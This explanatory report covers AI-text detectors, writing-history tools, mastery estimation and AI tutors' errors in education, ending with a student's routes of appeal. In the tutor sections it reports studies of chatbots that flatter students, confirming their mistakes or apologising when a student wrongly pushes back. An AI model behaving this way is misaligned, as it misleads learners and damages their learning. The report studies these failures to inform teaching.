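The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many students use AI. If a detector catches 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others, then in a set of 1,000 essays, 500 of them written by AI, 5 of 405 flags would be wrong. If AI wrote 20 of the 1,000, about 10 of 26 flags would be wrong. The real share of AI-written essays can be high. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, used the detector GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American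 master's programme in public policy. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that GPTZero rated as mainly AI-written, although the programme banned AI.

When more students use AI, a flag is more likely to be correct, but an honest student still faces the same 1% risk of a false flag on every essay. Over 40 essays in a degree, the chance of at least one false flag would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%, assuming the errors fall at random. If some students' writing style tends to trigger the detector, those students will get repeated flags and most others will get none.

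Teachers who distrust detectors and rely on their own judgement instead will probably do worse. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had labelled as AI-written. When the officers leaned towards AI, their judgement matched GPTZero's label 68% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. They were therefore about twice as likely to suspect an AI essay as a human one. In the invented class where AI wrote one essay in ten, such a suspicion would raise the probability that an essay was AI-written from 10% to only 19%, so about four suspicions in five would be wrong.

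### How detectors work

Some detectors measure *perplexity*, which is how unlikely a language model rates each word given the words before it. If the model gave every word in an essay a one-in-ten chance, the perplexity would be 10. Language models tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity suggests that AI wrote the text. The research group Epoch AI says GPTZero relies on perplexity and on how much it varies within the text.

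Other detectors learn the difference from examples. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, trained several detectors, each on 3,164 human-written abstracts of scientific papers and an AI rewrite of each abstract. They then ran each detector on thousands of other human-written abstracts and set its threshold to flag 1% of them. A developer can choose almost any false-positive rate this way, but a stricter threshold lets more AI text through.

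The score a teacher sees from an AI detector is usually not the probability that the student used AI. The AI conference NeurIPS used the commercial detector Pangram to screen submissions in 2026. Pangram divides a paper into stretches of text, estimates the probability that each contains AI writing, and flags those above 0.75. The score is the percentage of stretches flagged. A paper can score 100% even if people wrote many of its sentences, because a stretch can be flagged when only part of it is AI writing.

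### How often the current detectors are wrong

The best commercial detectors now rarely flag text that a person wrote without AI. In June 2026, Epoch AI tested three of them on 495 passages that well-known bloggers, novelists and scientists had published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19. The detectors also caught nearly all the passages that three AI models wrote from simple instructions, but they missed 10% to 18% when the models imitated a particular author's style.

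Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues got similar results for untouched human text in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). They used 642 abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013 to 2015.

| Test | Human writing | Share flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Isley and colleagues | Applicants' essays from before ChatGPT | GPTZero 0.8% and Pangram 0.3% of applicants |
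| Epoch AI | 495 published passages of about 500 words | GPTZero and Pangram 0%, Originality.ai 4% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 scientific abstracts from 2009 to 2018 | Pangram 0.02% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015 | GPTZero and Pangram 0% |

The admissions essays are the closest to ordinary student work. Each applicant wrote about five, so the rate of false flags per essay is even lower. None of these tests used school homework, and the true error rate could be about 0.6% even though there were no errors in 495 passages. But if Pangram's rate on student essays were near 0.3%, it would wrongly flag 3 of the 900 honest students in the invented class, against 80 correct flags. The base-rate argument is a strong objection to a detector with a 5% error rate, but people often repeat it as if it applied equally to all detectors.

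Free detectors are far worse. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary of University of Chicago research, reports that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human-written text. A teacher who checks an essay on a free website may be using a detector this inaccurate.

Detectors miss more text from some AI models than from others. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite abstracts. The detector Pangram labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human, but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. Nakajima and Mizuno's own detectors usually worked on new models but sometimes failed suddenly. One caught over 99% of the rewrites by Meta's previous model but only 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. The failures came when a new model's vocabulary differed sharply from that of older models.

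A teacher therefore learns little when a detector doesn't flag an essay. If the detector misses 80% of the AI-written essays in the invented class, an unflagged essay still has about an 8% chance of being AI-written, down from 10% before the check.

Running several detectors doesn't solve this. Nakajima and Mizuno trained one detector for each of the 23 models, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, and flagged a text if any detector did. They caught nearly all the AI-generated text, but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. Flagging only texts that several detectors agree on would reduce these errors, but only to a limited extent, because detectors often make the same mistakes.

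### Non-native writers

The best-known evidence of bias is a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues. As *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts, seven detectors examined 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged at most about three of the same essays, but they flagged 18. This is a good reason not to treat a second detector's agreement as confirmation.

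Perplexity probably explains much of this bias. A writer with a smaller English vocabulary tends to use common words, which a language model can easily predict. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the false-positive rate fell to 11.6%. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that detectors flagged more essays by American eighth-graders after ChatGPT simplified the words.

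Later results depend heavily on the detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 openly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote before ChatGPT. One detector flagged almost none as AI-written and another flagged all of them. Human editing cut one detector's false-positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%. One of the researchers works for the company that did the editing, but these mixed results don't obviously favour it.

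With GPTZero, Isley and colleagues found no higher false-positive rate among international applicants, or among those who had to take an English test. But applicants to a competitive master's programme write better English than many students, so the result may not hold in a school with recent arrivals. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a finding by Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker includes an AI detector. The company reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. The paper also describes anecdotal reports of detectors mistaking autistic people's writing for AI.

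AI detectors can fail in languages other than English. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), one popular free detector flagged 81.4% of human passages in Kazakh and rated human text as more AI-like than AI text. Another flagged 25.5% of human passages overall, but 87.6% of 50-word excerpts. Bias between native and non-native writers can also change direction. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that non-native writers of Czech were on average harder to predict than native writers, so a perplexity-based detector would tend to favour them.

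### Light editing

Many students write their own essay and then ask a chatbot to improve the English. Karr and colleagues imitated this by having Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, refine each of their abstracts. After this refinement, GPTZero flagged 38% of the older abstracts and 49% of the newer ones, and Pangram flagged 64% and 80%. The researchers had told the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, so it changed more than grammar and spelling. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) tested smaller changes with earlier versions of the detectors. After a small Meta model made edits that the paper calls extremely minor, Pangram flagged 43% of texts and GPTZero 65%.

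Suppose that 200 of the 900 honest students in the invented class have a chatbot polish their essays, as the course allows. If the detector flags 40% of those essays, it flags 80 students who followed the rules, the same as the number of students flagged for essays AI wrote. The detector may be right that all 160 essays involved AI, but half of them involve no misconduct. A lower false-positive rate on purely human writing wouldn't help these 80 students. If the course banned polishing, the same flags would correctly identify misconduct, so a detector's error rate depends partly on the course's rules.

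Detectors are also poor at measuring how much of an essay AI wrote. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* describes a test of Turnitin on partly AI-written essays. Turnitin's score was often too high when AI had written 15% to 40% of the words, and consistently too low when AI had written 70% to 100%. A university that based penalties on these scores would therefore be too harsh on light users and too lenient on heavy ones.

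Karr and colleagues also found that software designed to disguise AI text defeated both detectors almost completely. So a student who openly polishes their own work is more likely to be flagged than one who uses such software to disguise a chatbot's essay.

Universities disagree about how to use AI detectors. In June 2026, Mashabane (2026) reported in *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* that some South African universities had dropped them and that many others refused to treat their results as conclusive. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) argues for training and agreed rules instead of bans, and warns that most detectors struggle with essays that people and AI wrote together. The accuracy results give some support to both positions. A flag from a good commercial detector on a long English essay is strong evidence that AI produced some of the wording,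 but weak evidence about who had the ideas or whether the student broke a rule, so it shouldn't be the only basis for an accusation.

### Writing-history tools

A detector analyzes only the finished essay. A writing-history tool records how the student produced it, including when they added text, how much they added at once, how long they paused and what they deleted. A person composing an essay types in short bursts and goes back to change things, while a pasted essay appears as one large insertion.

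Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, compared 1,447 real writing sessions, most of which included some AI suggestions, with 400 simulated sessions in which a student pastes in an AI essay and lightly edits it. The largest single burst of text had a median length of 1,477 characters in the simulated sessions, compared with 242 in real sessions with little or no AI and 167 in real sessions with more. A program trained on features like burst size mistook only one of the 1,447 real sessions for wholesale pasting.

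That result is weaker than it looks, because Davalos and Zhang wrote the simulation themselves and large insertions define it. They acknowledge this and say the method needs testing in real courses. The tool also could not reliably tell ordinary AI help from unassisted writing. Writers kept 93% of the characters the AI inserted but accepted them in small pieces, so their histories looked normal, and a student who relied heavily on AI in this way would not stand out.

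Honest students can also produce a suspicious history by drafting in another program, dictating, working offline or pasting in a teacher's template. Davalos and Zhang tried a simple rule that flags any burst of text over 511 characters. It caught 97% of the simulated pasting and flagged 1.7% of the real sessions, but their participants all wrote inside the recording software. If one in ten honest students in the invented class drafted elsewhere and pasted the text in, the rule would flag at least 90 honest students, along with 97 of the 100 who used AI. Nearly half of the flags would then be wrong.

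A writing history may therefore be more useful for clearing a student than for accusing one. After a flag from the detector with a 1% false-positive rate, the odds are 80 to 9 that AI wrote the essay. Suppose 60% of honest students can show two weeks of steady drafting, but only 3% of those who handed in an AI essay can. If the flagged student can show it, the odds become 80 × 0.03 = 2.4 to 9 × 0.6 = 5.4, and the probability of AI authorship falls from 90% to 31%. The drafting percentages are made up, and the calculation assumes that the two kinds of evidence err independently, but it shows why it makes sense to look at the history before deciding.

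Statistics on a whole class can't replace evidence about individuals. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) analyses a course in which students' midterm and final scores had a correlation of 0.06, when 0.4 to 0.7 would be normal without outside help. Widespread AI use would explain that, but so would a final exam on very different material. The analysis can't show how many students used AI, or which ones.

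### Estimating mastery from answers

Even if a school knows that a student did the work, it may not know what the student learned. AI tutors and practice platforms try to estimate this from their logs. The classic method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Adak and colleagues credit to a 1994 paper by Corbett and Anderson. It treats each skill, such as expanding a bracket, as something the student either has or hasn't mastered, and uses four numbers:

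| Parameter | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior mastery | Probability that the student already has the skill | 0.4 |
| Learning | Probability that a student without the skill gains it from one question | 0.1 |
| Slip | Probability that a student with the skill answers wrongly | 0.1 |
| Guess | Probability that a student without the skill answers correctly | 0.2 |

When the student answers correctly, Bayes' theorem gives

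(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75

The software then raises the estimate to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775, because a student without the skill may have gained it by doing the question. This becomes the prior for the next question. A wrong answer would have cut the estimate from 0.4 to about 0.08 before this adjustment for learning.

Now suppose the student has a chatbot open, which raises the chance of a correct answer without mastery from 0.2 to 0.8. The same correct answer gives

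0.36 / (0.36 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.36 / 0.84 ≈ 0.43

The estimate has hardly moved from 0.4, because nearly everyone gets the question right with help. Software that doesn't account for the chatbot will calculate 0.75, and 0.93 after a second correct answer, even without the learning step. Software that does account for it would reach only 0.68 after ten correct answers in a row. The learning step adds to the overestimate, because it gives credit for practice whether or not the student did any thinking.

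One remedy is to give less weight to answers that probably involved AI. *Beyond Response Scoring* (2026) proposes this for short mathematics answers, using a different model of mastery. The weight is one minus the probability of AI help, with a minimum of 0.3. In the bracket example, an answer with a 90% probability of AI help would raise the estimate from 0.4 to 0.51 instead of 0.75. This method needs a reliable probability of AI help, because a detector's mistakes will carry over into the estimates of learning. An honest student whose answers look like a chatbot's would need many more correct answers to show the same mastery.

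### Estimating mastery from conversation

Conversations with an AI tutor don't come as a neat list of right and wrong answers. *Knowledge tracing from dialogue* treats each question the tutor asks as a small test. Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, had a language model estimate the student's ability and the difficulty of the tutor's next question from the conversation so far. They then predicted the reply with a formula from exam research:

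probability of a correct reply = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (ability − difficulty)))

When a student's ability equals a question's difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. The number α sets how quickly that probability changes as the gap between ability and difficulty grows. Including difficulty makes sense because a student who has improved may still get the next question wrong if the tutor has made it harder.

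On real chats between students and human tutors on Eedi's platform, this method correctly predicted 64% of the time whether the student's next reply would be right. Its AUC was 0.65, meaning that it had a 65% chance of rating a randomly chosen correct reply as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The AUC was 0.77 on conversations with simulated students, which is another reason to distrust results from simulations. Ignoring difficulty lowered the AUC on real chats by less than 0.005.

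Dedicated tracing software does better when it has plenty of ordinary answers to learn from. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a neural network built for knowledge tracing with a language model on a large public dataset. The neural network's AUC was 0.83. The language model did worse even after nearly 198 hours of extra training, and its estimates of mastery sometimes moved in the wrong direction. The same type of neural network reached only 0.55 on the Eedi chats, probably because a short conversation contains little information about a student. An AI tutor therefore shouldn't report what a student has mastered after a five-minute chat.

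### Do the estimates predict unassisted tests?

Huang et al. and Hooshyar et al. tested only how well software predicts a student's next answer on a platform, not how well it predicts results on a test taken without help. If students use a chatbot for all their practice, software can learn to predict their next assisted answer very well and still predict their exam results badly.

The little evidence from exams isn't encouraging. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* describes a course in which students averaged about 95% on assignments, which leaves little room to tell them apart, while their scores on exams without AI varied more. The researchers counted how often the AI had solved problems for each student and how often it had given only light help. Neither count significantly predicted exam scores, and each explained less than an additional 1% of the variation.

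In the ALEKS records, results on word problems improved relative to graph problems in unsupervised tests after ChatGPT's release, but got worse in supervised tests. A platform that judged learning by the unsupervised answers would have reported progress while students were remembering less.

ALEKS also has a feature that other tutors could copy. According to Rismanchian and colleagues, about one question in 30 on the placement test is an extra one that the software chooses without using its estimate of the student. If students answer these questions under supervision, the results are an independent check on that estimate. Suppose a tutor reports a 90% chance that each of 100 students has mastered brackets, with a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2. Then about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 83% of them should get a supervised question right. If only 60 do, the true share with mastery is nearer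 57%, and the school should not rely on the tutor's figure.

### Should a provider measure its own success?

A provider has every answer and message from its students, so it can and should measure things that outsiders can't. But it also chooses which results to report. If Eedi had reported the results of the follow-up questions from its 2026 trial but not those of the standardised test, it would have misled its customers even though everything it reported was true.

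Karr and colleagues note that vendors of AI detectors advertise false-positive rates below 1%, and independent tests of Pangram and GPTZero on purely human text roughly confirm this. But the figure leaves out students who polish their own work with AI, and these students may account for most of the disputed cases.

Providers do publish unwelcome results. Eedi released its disappointing test scores, and the ALEKS study, which came largely from the platform's owner, casts doubt on the platform's unsupervised scores. Outside researchers aren't always fully independent either. GPTZero gave Isley and colleagues free access to its software. Who does the analysis seems to matter less than whether students take a test without AI, whether someone other than the provider wrote and marked it, and whether the researchers named it as the main outcome before seeing the results.

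### The cost of recording everything

Writing histories and tutor logs require recording students while they work. Davalos and Zhang point out that their method needs only the size and timing of changes, recorded as rarely as every 45 seconds, and not the words themselves. That is much less intrusive than storing every keystroke. They also want schools to tell students in advance what the software records, let them see the same timeline as the teacher, treat a flag as a reason to talk, not a verdict, and check error rates for different groups before using the tool. Checking by group matters because people writing in a second language pause differently.

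Tutor conversations can reveal more about a student, who may admit to not understanding last year's work or mention trouble at home. The provider stores those messages along with the mathematics work. Uploading an essay to a detector also gives a student's work to another company, and Karr and colleagues remind schools to follow American and European privacy law before uploading anything.

Recording may also make students less willing to be wrong. Davalos and Zhang analysed existing logs, so their work can't show how students behave when they know a teacher may read everything. But knowledge tracing gives students a reason to avoid mistakes. One wrong answer lowers the bracket student's estimate from 0.4 to 0.08, and if that estimate counts towards a grade, the safest choice is to check each answer with a chatbot first. The student then misses the practice, and the estimate no longer measures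 what the student knows.

The Stanford tutorials avoided this by scoring preparation and effort, so students did not lose marks for getting stuck. A school could do something similar with software by using the practice logs only to choose the next problem, deleting them at the end of the course, and basing grades on short supervised quizzes. Teachers would lose some evidence about homework, but that evidence is already weak because students can use chatbots at home.

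## What happens to students when an AI tutor is wrong?

An error by an AI tutor does lasting harm if the student doesn't notice it and still believes it in the exam. Researchers know a fair amount about whether students notice errors, and much less about how long the damage lasts.

What happens to a student depends largely on the kind of error. A tutor might reject correct work, confirm a mistake, teach a false fact, such as that the 2 in 2(x + 3) = 14 multiplies only the x, or give bad study advice, such as telling the student to move on from brackets to quadratics too soon. *EduWild* (2026), which analyses 900 real conversations with chatbots that teachers had set up, calls rejected correct work a "false error" and a confirmed mistake a "missed error". In its example of a missed error, a student writes 7 × 8 = 54 and the chatbot replies, "Exactly right, well done."

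### Who notices a false fact?

For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic being taught. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the 177 college students and adult learners who took part could check the chatbot's replies in an online textbook or with a search engine. They earned a small bonus for reporting problems, but had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error.

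Participants who encountered chatbot errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for a group whose chatbot made none. They had the chatbot open while they worked, so a wrong explanation could lead straight to a wrong answer, and the gap probably overstates how much the errors would have lowered their scores on a later exam. The planted errors were also relevant to the problems, unlike many real errors. But Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors harmed learning and lowered participants' confidence in their own ability.

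Many participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with something they already knew. This works for an expert, but a student who is new to standard deviations may not know enough to notice a false explanation. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did because it was fluent. Participants who trusted it less caught more errors, while non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots reported fewer. Practice scores fell most among women and among people who knew little statistics. Tiffany Li therefore suggests holding back such chatbots until students have learned the basics.

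Asking the chatbot again is also a poor check. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) gave GPT-5.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, screenshots of physics questions and asked each one 100 times. On two of the mechanics questions, the model chose the same wrong answer every time. A student who asked twice would probably have taken the repeated answer as confirmation.

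Students do much better when someone asks them to judge a solution. Deutsch and Oca showed four of GPT-5.1's solutions, two of them wrong, to 38 engineering students who had taken or were taking a relevant course. The students rejected 92% of the wrong solutions, but also 21% of the correct ones, which matters because most of a tutor's replies are correct. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (Herklotz, 2025) reported errors in about 7% of an AI's comments on a mock statistics exam. If 70 of 1,000 comments were wrong and students judged them as the engineers did, they would reject about 64 wrong comments and 196 right ones, so three quarters of their objections would be mistaken.

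The engineering students were mostly very confident whether or not they had judged a solution correctly, so their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. More frequent AI users judged fewer solutions correctly, but this finding is weak because it is based on 38 students and four solutions.

One experiment seems to contradict this. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to get no feedback on 12 mathematics problems, or feedback with errors in none, half or all of the messages. Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved more than those who got no feedback. They were more confused and spent longer on the problems, so they had probably noticed the errors and worked out the mathematics themselves. The group with errors in half the messages showed no significant gain.

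Students may soon learn to ignore a tutor that is always wrong, but real AI tutors are right most of the time, so students have good reason to trust them. The tests before and after also used the same questions, so the gains don't show that learners could solve new ones. For these reasons, the statistics experiment is a better guide to ordinary use, although its planted errors were unusually damaging.

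### Wrong verdicts on a student's work

*Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, a 2023 paper by Tiffany Li, Hsu and colleagues, examines a program simpler than a language model that marked answers in a programming course at the University of Illinois, before language models were common in classrooms. Students read short pieces of code and described in plain English what each one did. The program marked each description right or wrong and always showed model answers.

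The researchers set the program to mark every answer to some questions right and every answer to others wrong. Of the students analysed, 36 worked alone online and 29 explained their thinking to an interviewer. The students then answered slightly changed versions of the questions without feedback.

| What the program did | Judged their own answer accurately: online / interview | Right on the changed question: online / interview |
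|---|---|---|
| Marked a wrong answer right | 4% / 32% | 10% / 28% |
| Marked a wrong answer wrong | 77% / 68% | 32% / 37% |
| Marked a right answer wrong | 53% / 78% | 32% / 73% |
| Marked a right answer right | 100% / 98% | 77% / 78% |

Students rarely noticed when the program passed a wrong answer. The 4% figure understates how often they did, because 17 of the 36 online students later said that they hadn't reported every mistake they noticed. But even in interviews, students missed about two thirds of these errors. Online students typically spent 7 seconds on the feedback after the program passed a wrong answer, and many skimmed or skipped the model answers that would have shown them the mistake. They then got 10% of the changed questions right, compared with 32% when the program had correctly failed their answer. Li and colleagues still found harm after allowing for differences between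 students and questions.

Students were much more suspicious of being marked wrong than of being marked right. On average, they believed that the program failed about a third of correct answers but passed only about a tenth of wrong ones. Wrongful rejections did harm online, where some students reworded a good description until it was too vague to count as correct. They did little harm in interviews, perhaps because explaining their reasoning made students think the question through again. The online figures for rejection come from only 19 cases.

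Stronger students missed more of the wrong answers that had been marked correct, and lost more as a result, whereas in the statistics experiment people with little prior knowledge lost most. These findings are compatible because a weak student lacks the knowledge to question a new fact, while a strong student may be surer of a wrong answer and see no reason to reread it.

The program's marking was about 87% accurate, and the course's teaching assistants were not measurably better. Li and colleagues also describe laboratory experiments in which false feedback on simple tasks made people less likely to learn them, whether the feedback came from a person or a computer.

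### Agreement and bad advice

A chatbot can also agree with a mistake the student has argued for. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, had 24 students debug two machine-learning programs, each with four planted flaws. The students used a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions for one program and one that corrected them for the other. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received the same analysis of what the student had misunderstood.

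With the agreeable chatbot, students gave up fewer misconceptions and did significantly worse on the task. They relied too heavily on unhelpful replies in 47% of their interactions, compared with 3% with the other chatbot. Yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference between them. The study is small, but the same students used both chatbots, so they could compare them directly.

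Confirming a student's mistake is probably the hardest of an AI tutor's common errors to notice, because the reply fits what the student already thinks. It can also be the most frequent. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026) coded 1,170 exchanges between schoolchildren and Google's Gemini while the children built simple programs. The AI missed an existing mistake in 31.7% of cases and reported a mistake that wasn't there in 4.1%.

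Bad study advice may be even harder to notice. A student can check x = 5.5 by putting it back into the equation, but can't check the advice to skip brackets that way. The student's own sense of progress won't help much, since students can overestimate what they have learned, as those with GPT Tutor did. Researchers have barely studied bad study advice, and marking experiments will reveal little about it, since Herklotz found that few of the AI's comments gave any advice about how to study.

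### Does the error last until the exam?

When a student solves ten equations with the wrong bracket rule and an AI tutor marks every answer right, the student practises the mistake ten times. This should make the false rule stick, but experiments have not tracked such errors for long enough to measure whether it does. The programming students took their second test straight after the first, and Steinbach and colleagues leave long-term effects to later research.

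Some evidence suggests that removing the source of the error isn't enough. In one older experiment that Li and colleagues cite, people who had received inaccurate feedback did not immediately start learning when the feedback became accurate.

The Turkish trial comes closest to testing real errors in real classrooms, and its result is milder, since GPT Base's faulty methods did not significantly affect students' performance on the matching exam problems. But the students took the exam right after practicing, and they had all just heard a teacher explain the topic.

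That teacher is an important safeguard, and one reason an AI tutor's error differs from a textbook's. Everyone in the class has the same textbook, so if one student spots a misprint, the teacher can correct it for all of them. In a private chat, one student may be the only person who sees the mistake. Studies that compare learning from the same error in a textbook, a lesson and a chat would show how much this matters, but there seem to be few or none.

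### Warnings and source links

Most chatbots warn that they can make mistakes. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, tested such a warning with 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo who were learning to solve pairs of equations. Some students read that Maddox, the tutor's cartoon fox, could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. Others read only that they should pay attention to its messages.

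The warned students asked for about 45% more hints than the unwarned students, but the two groups did not differ significantly in error rate or time per step. The extra hints came from the fox character that the warning had told students to doubt. The tutor followed fixed rules and made no mistakes, so the experiment can't show whether warned students would have caught any. Cancelled classes also left too few test scores to measure learning.

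A chatbot can also express doubt in every reply. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, found that this made learners less likely to adopt wrong answers but had mixed effects on learning. Students can't tell which replies to doubt if the chatbot expresses doubt in all of them, and some learners may have stopped using it. Shorter replies helped learners detect errors in logic but did not lead them to consult other sources more often.

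That result is a reason to doubt that source links will help much. A link helps only if the student opens it and understands the page, and the statistics learners missed most of the errors even though they had a textbook and a search engine. A link to the exact sentence that supports a claim would be easier to check, so it is the version most worth testing.

Students can also practise checking an AI's work. *Beyond the Perfect Assistant* (2026) describes AlgoGPT, a programming tutor with a mode in which the student gives instructions and the AI deliberately writes code with subtle mistakes for the student to find. These mistakes are safer than accidental ones because the student expects them.

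### When the tutor admits a mistake

Students forgive mistakes fairly easily. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students had a tutor they believed to be either human or AI. Noticing a mistake lowered their opinion of the tutor, but they usually explained it away, especially if the tutor acknowledged and corrected it. One student, who learned from the model answers that their AI tutor had accepted a wrong answer, said that AI "doesn't remember a lot, I guess." Students' reactions to human and AI tutors did not differ consistently.

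*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), an analysis of students' ChatGPT logs, found that apologies were the strongest positive predictor of students staying engaged, while wrong or contradictory replies predicted disengagement. Adak and colleagues cite a short 2026 paper by Meng and Lin, subtitled *Why saying "I was wrong" matters most*, as evidence that recovery from errors affects trust.

Trusting a tutor helps students only if the tutor is reliable. A model that gives in when students push back may apologise even when the student is wrong, which confirms the student's misconception. So when a tutor apologises, the student should look for an explanation of what was wrong and how the tutor knows. A tutor that can't explain this may just be agreeing with the student.

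### Documented cases

Reliable reports from schools and universities are rare. *The Anatomy of a Learning Stall* (Lopes, 2026) is a first-hand account of an undergraduate whose learning stalled, which Lopes blames on hallucinations, the false statements that language models make fluently. It is one teacher's view of one student, and researchers would need many more records this detailed.

In EdSurge's *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, a teacher reports that the tool sometimes took off marks because a screenshot had cut off the page or the handwriting was faint. When students complained, the teacher checked the work and restored the marks. Students were much quicker to challenge the AI than to challenge the teacher. No student in the account complained about getting too many marks, and complaints will rarely reveal cases where an AI confirms a student's mistake, because the student doesn't know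 that anything went wrong.

Teachers will not always catch the errors that students miss. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* describes an experiment in which teachers reviewed identical student work with a score they believed came from either an AI or another teacher. When the score was unfairly harsh, the gap in fairness was 22% larger if teachers believed it came from an AI. When the score was too generous, its supposed source made no significant difference.

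### What a correction must contain

A message that says only "Sorry, the answer is x = 4" does not correct the false rule about brackets. Research on misconceptions supports *refutation*, which states the wrong idea, says that it is wrong, and explains why the right idea works. People generally learn more from this than from a correct explanation alone, probably because they see the two ideas conflict. When a correction withdraws a claim without offering a replacement explanation, people often keep relying on the claim.

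The tutor should tell the student working on 2(x + 3) that its earlier rule, in which the 2 multiplied only the x, was false. It can then try both versions with x = 4. The false rule gives 2 × 4 + 3 = 11, while the correct calculation is 2 × (4 + 3) = 14, because the 2 multiplies everything inside the bracket, including the 3.

The student should then help correct the error. Nagashima and colleagues cite research in which students who studied and corrected wrong solutions understood algebra better than those who studied only correct ones. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), a tutor guided 99 learners towards fixing their own mistakes, and those who fixed more did better on later questions and were more motivated. Stronger learners may have fixed more of their mistakes anyway, so this doesn't prove that the guidance caused the better results.

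The evidence is stronger that conversation with an AI can shift a misconception, even when students know the AI is unreliable. *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which 165 students were warned that their AI "peer" could get up to 40% of questions wrong. Those who discussed common misconceptions about motion and force with it scored 10.5 percentage points higher on the final test than those who discussed the history of physics. The trial didn't vary the warning, so it can't show whether knowing about the errors helped.

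A correction should also cover what the student did after the error. The tutor needs to reopen the exercises it marked using the false rule, lower any estimate of mastery based on them, and ask the student to solve a new equation, such as 3(x + 2) = 21, without help. It should test the student again a week or two later, because a student who gets x = 5 straight after the correction may only be repeating the method on the screen.

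## What recourse does a student have after being misled or wrongly accused?

A correction from the tutor comes too late for a student who has already failed the exam. That student can still appeal, complain or sue, but most of the rules for doing so predate AI tutors.

Leah, an invented student, is on the statistics course with 120 students. Her university has bought an AI tutor that answers questions from the course materials. At the start of term, staff uploaded the new syllabus but left last year's in the same folder. When Leah asked what the exam would cover, the tutor used the old syllabus and told her that hypothesis tests weren't on it. She skipped the topic, left questions worth 25 marks blank, and scored 34 out of 100. The pass mark was 40.

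Leah earned her 34 marks from the other 75, a rate of about 45%. At that rate she would have earned about 11 of the missing 25 and passed with 45, and she needed only 6 of them to pass. Few students could show the effect of an error so clearly. If the tutor had instead approved some wrong working in October, nobody could say how many marks she had lost by January because of it.

The student should first save the conversation. In the UK and the EU, data protection law also entitles her to a copy of the personal data that the university and the provider hold about her, which should include her chats. They normally have a month to provide it.

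### Appealing the grade

Universities usually distinguish between an appeal, which challenges a result, and a complaint, which is about teaching or services. Appeals that dispute the marker's opinion rarely succeed, because universities treat marking as a matter of academic judgement. But Leah doesn't dispute her mark of 34, which her script deserves. She argues that the university gave her false information about the exam.

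She should therefore ask to sit the exam again as a first attempt, without a cap on her mark. Raising her mark to 45 would certify knowledge of hypothesis tests that she hasn't shown, and next year's lecturer would rely on it. A new attempt also requires very little from the university.

If the university refuses, she can go to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education (OIA), which handles student complaints in England and Wales. It is free, and students generally have 12 months from the university's final decision to complain. The OIA can't overrule academic judgement, but it can decide that a university treated a student unfairly and recommend a remedy. In a case that involved an online exam rather than AI, one university had to apologise and pay a student £6,000 for the "severe distress" it caused by mishandling a misconduct allegation, according to EdCentral.

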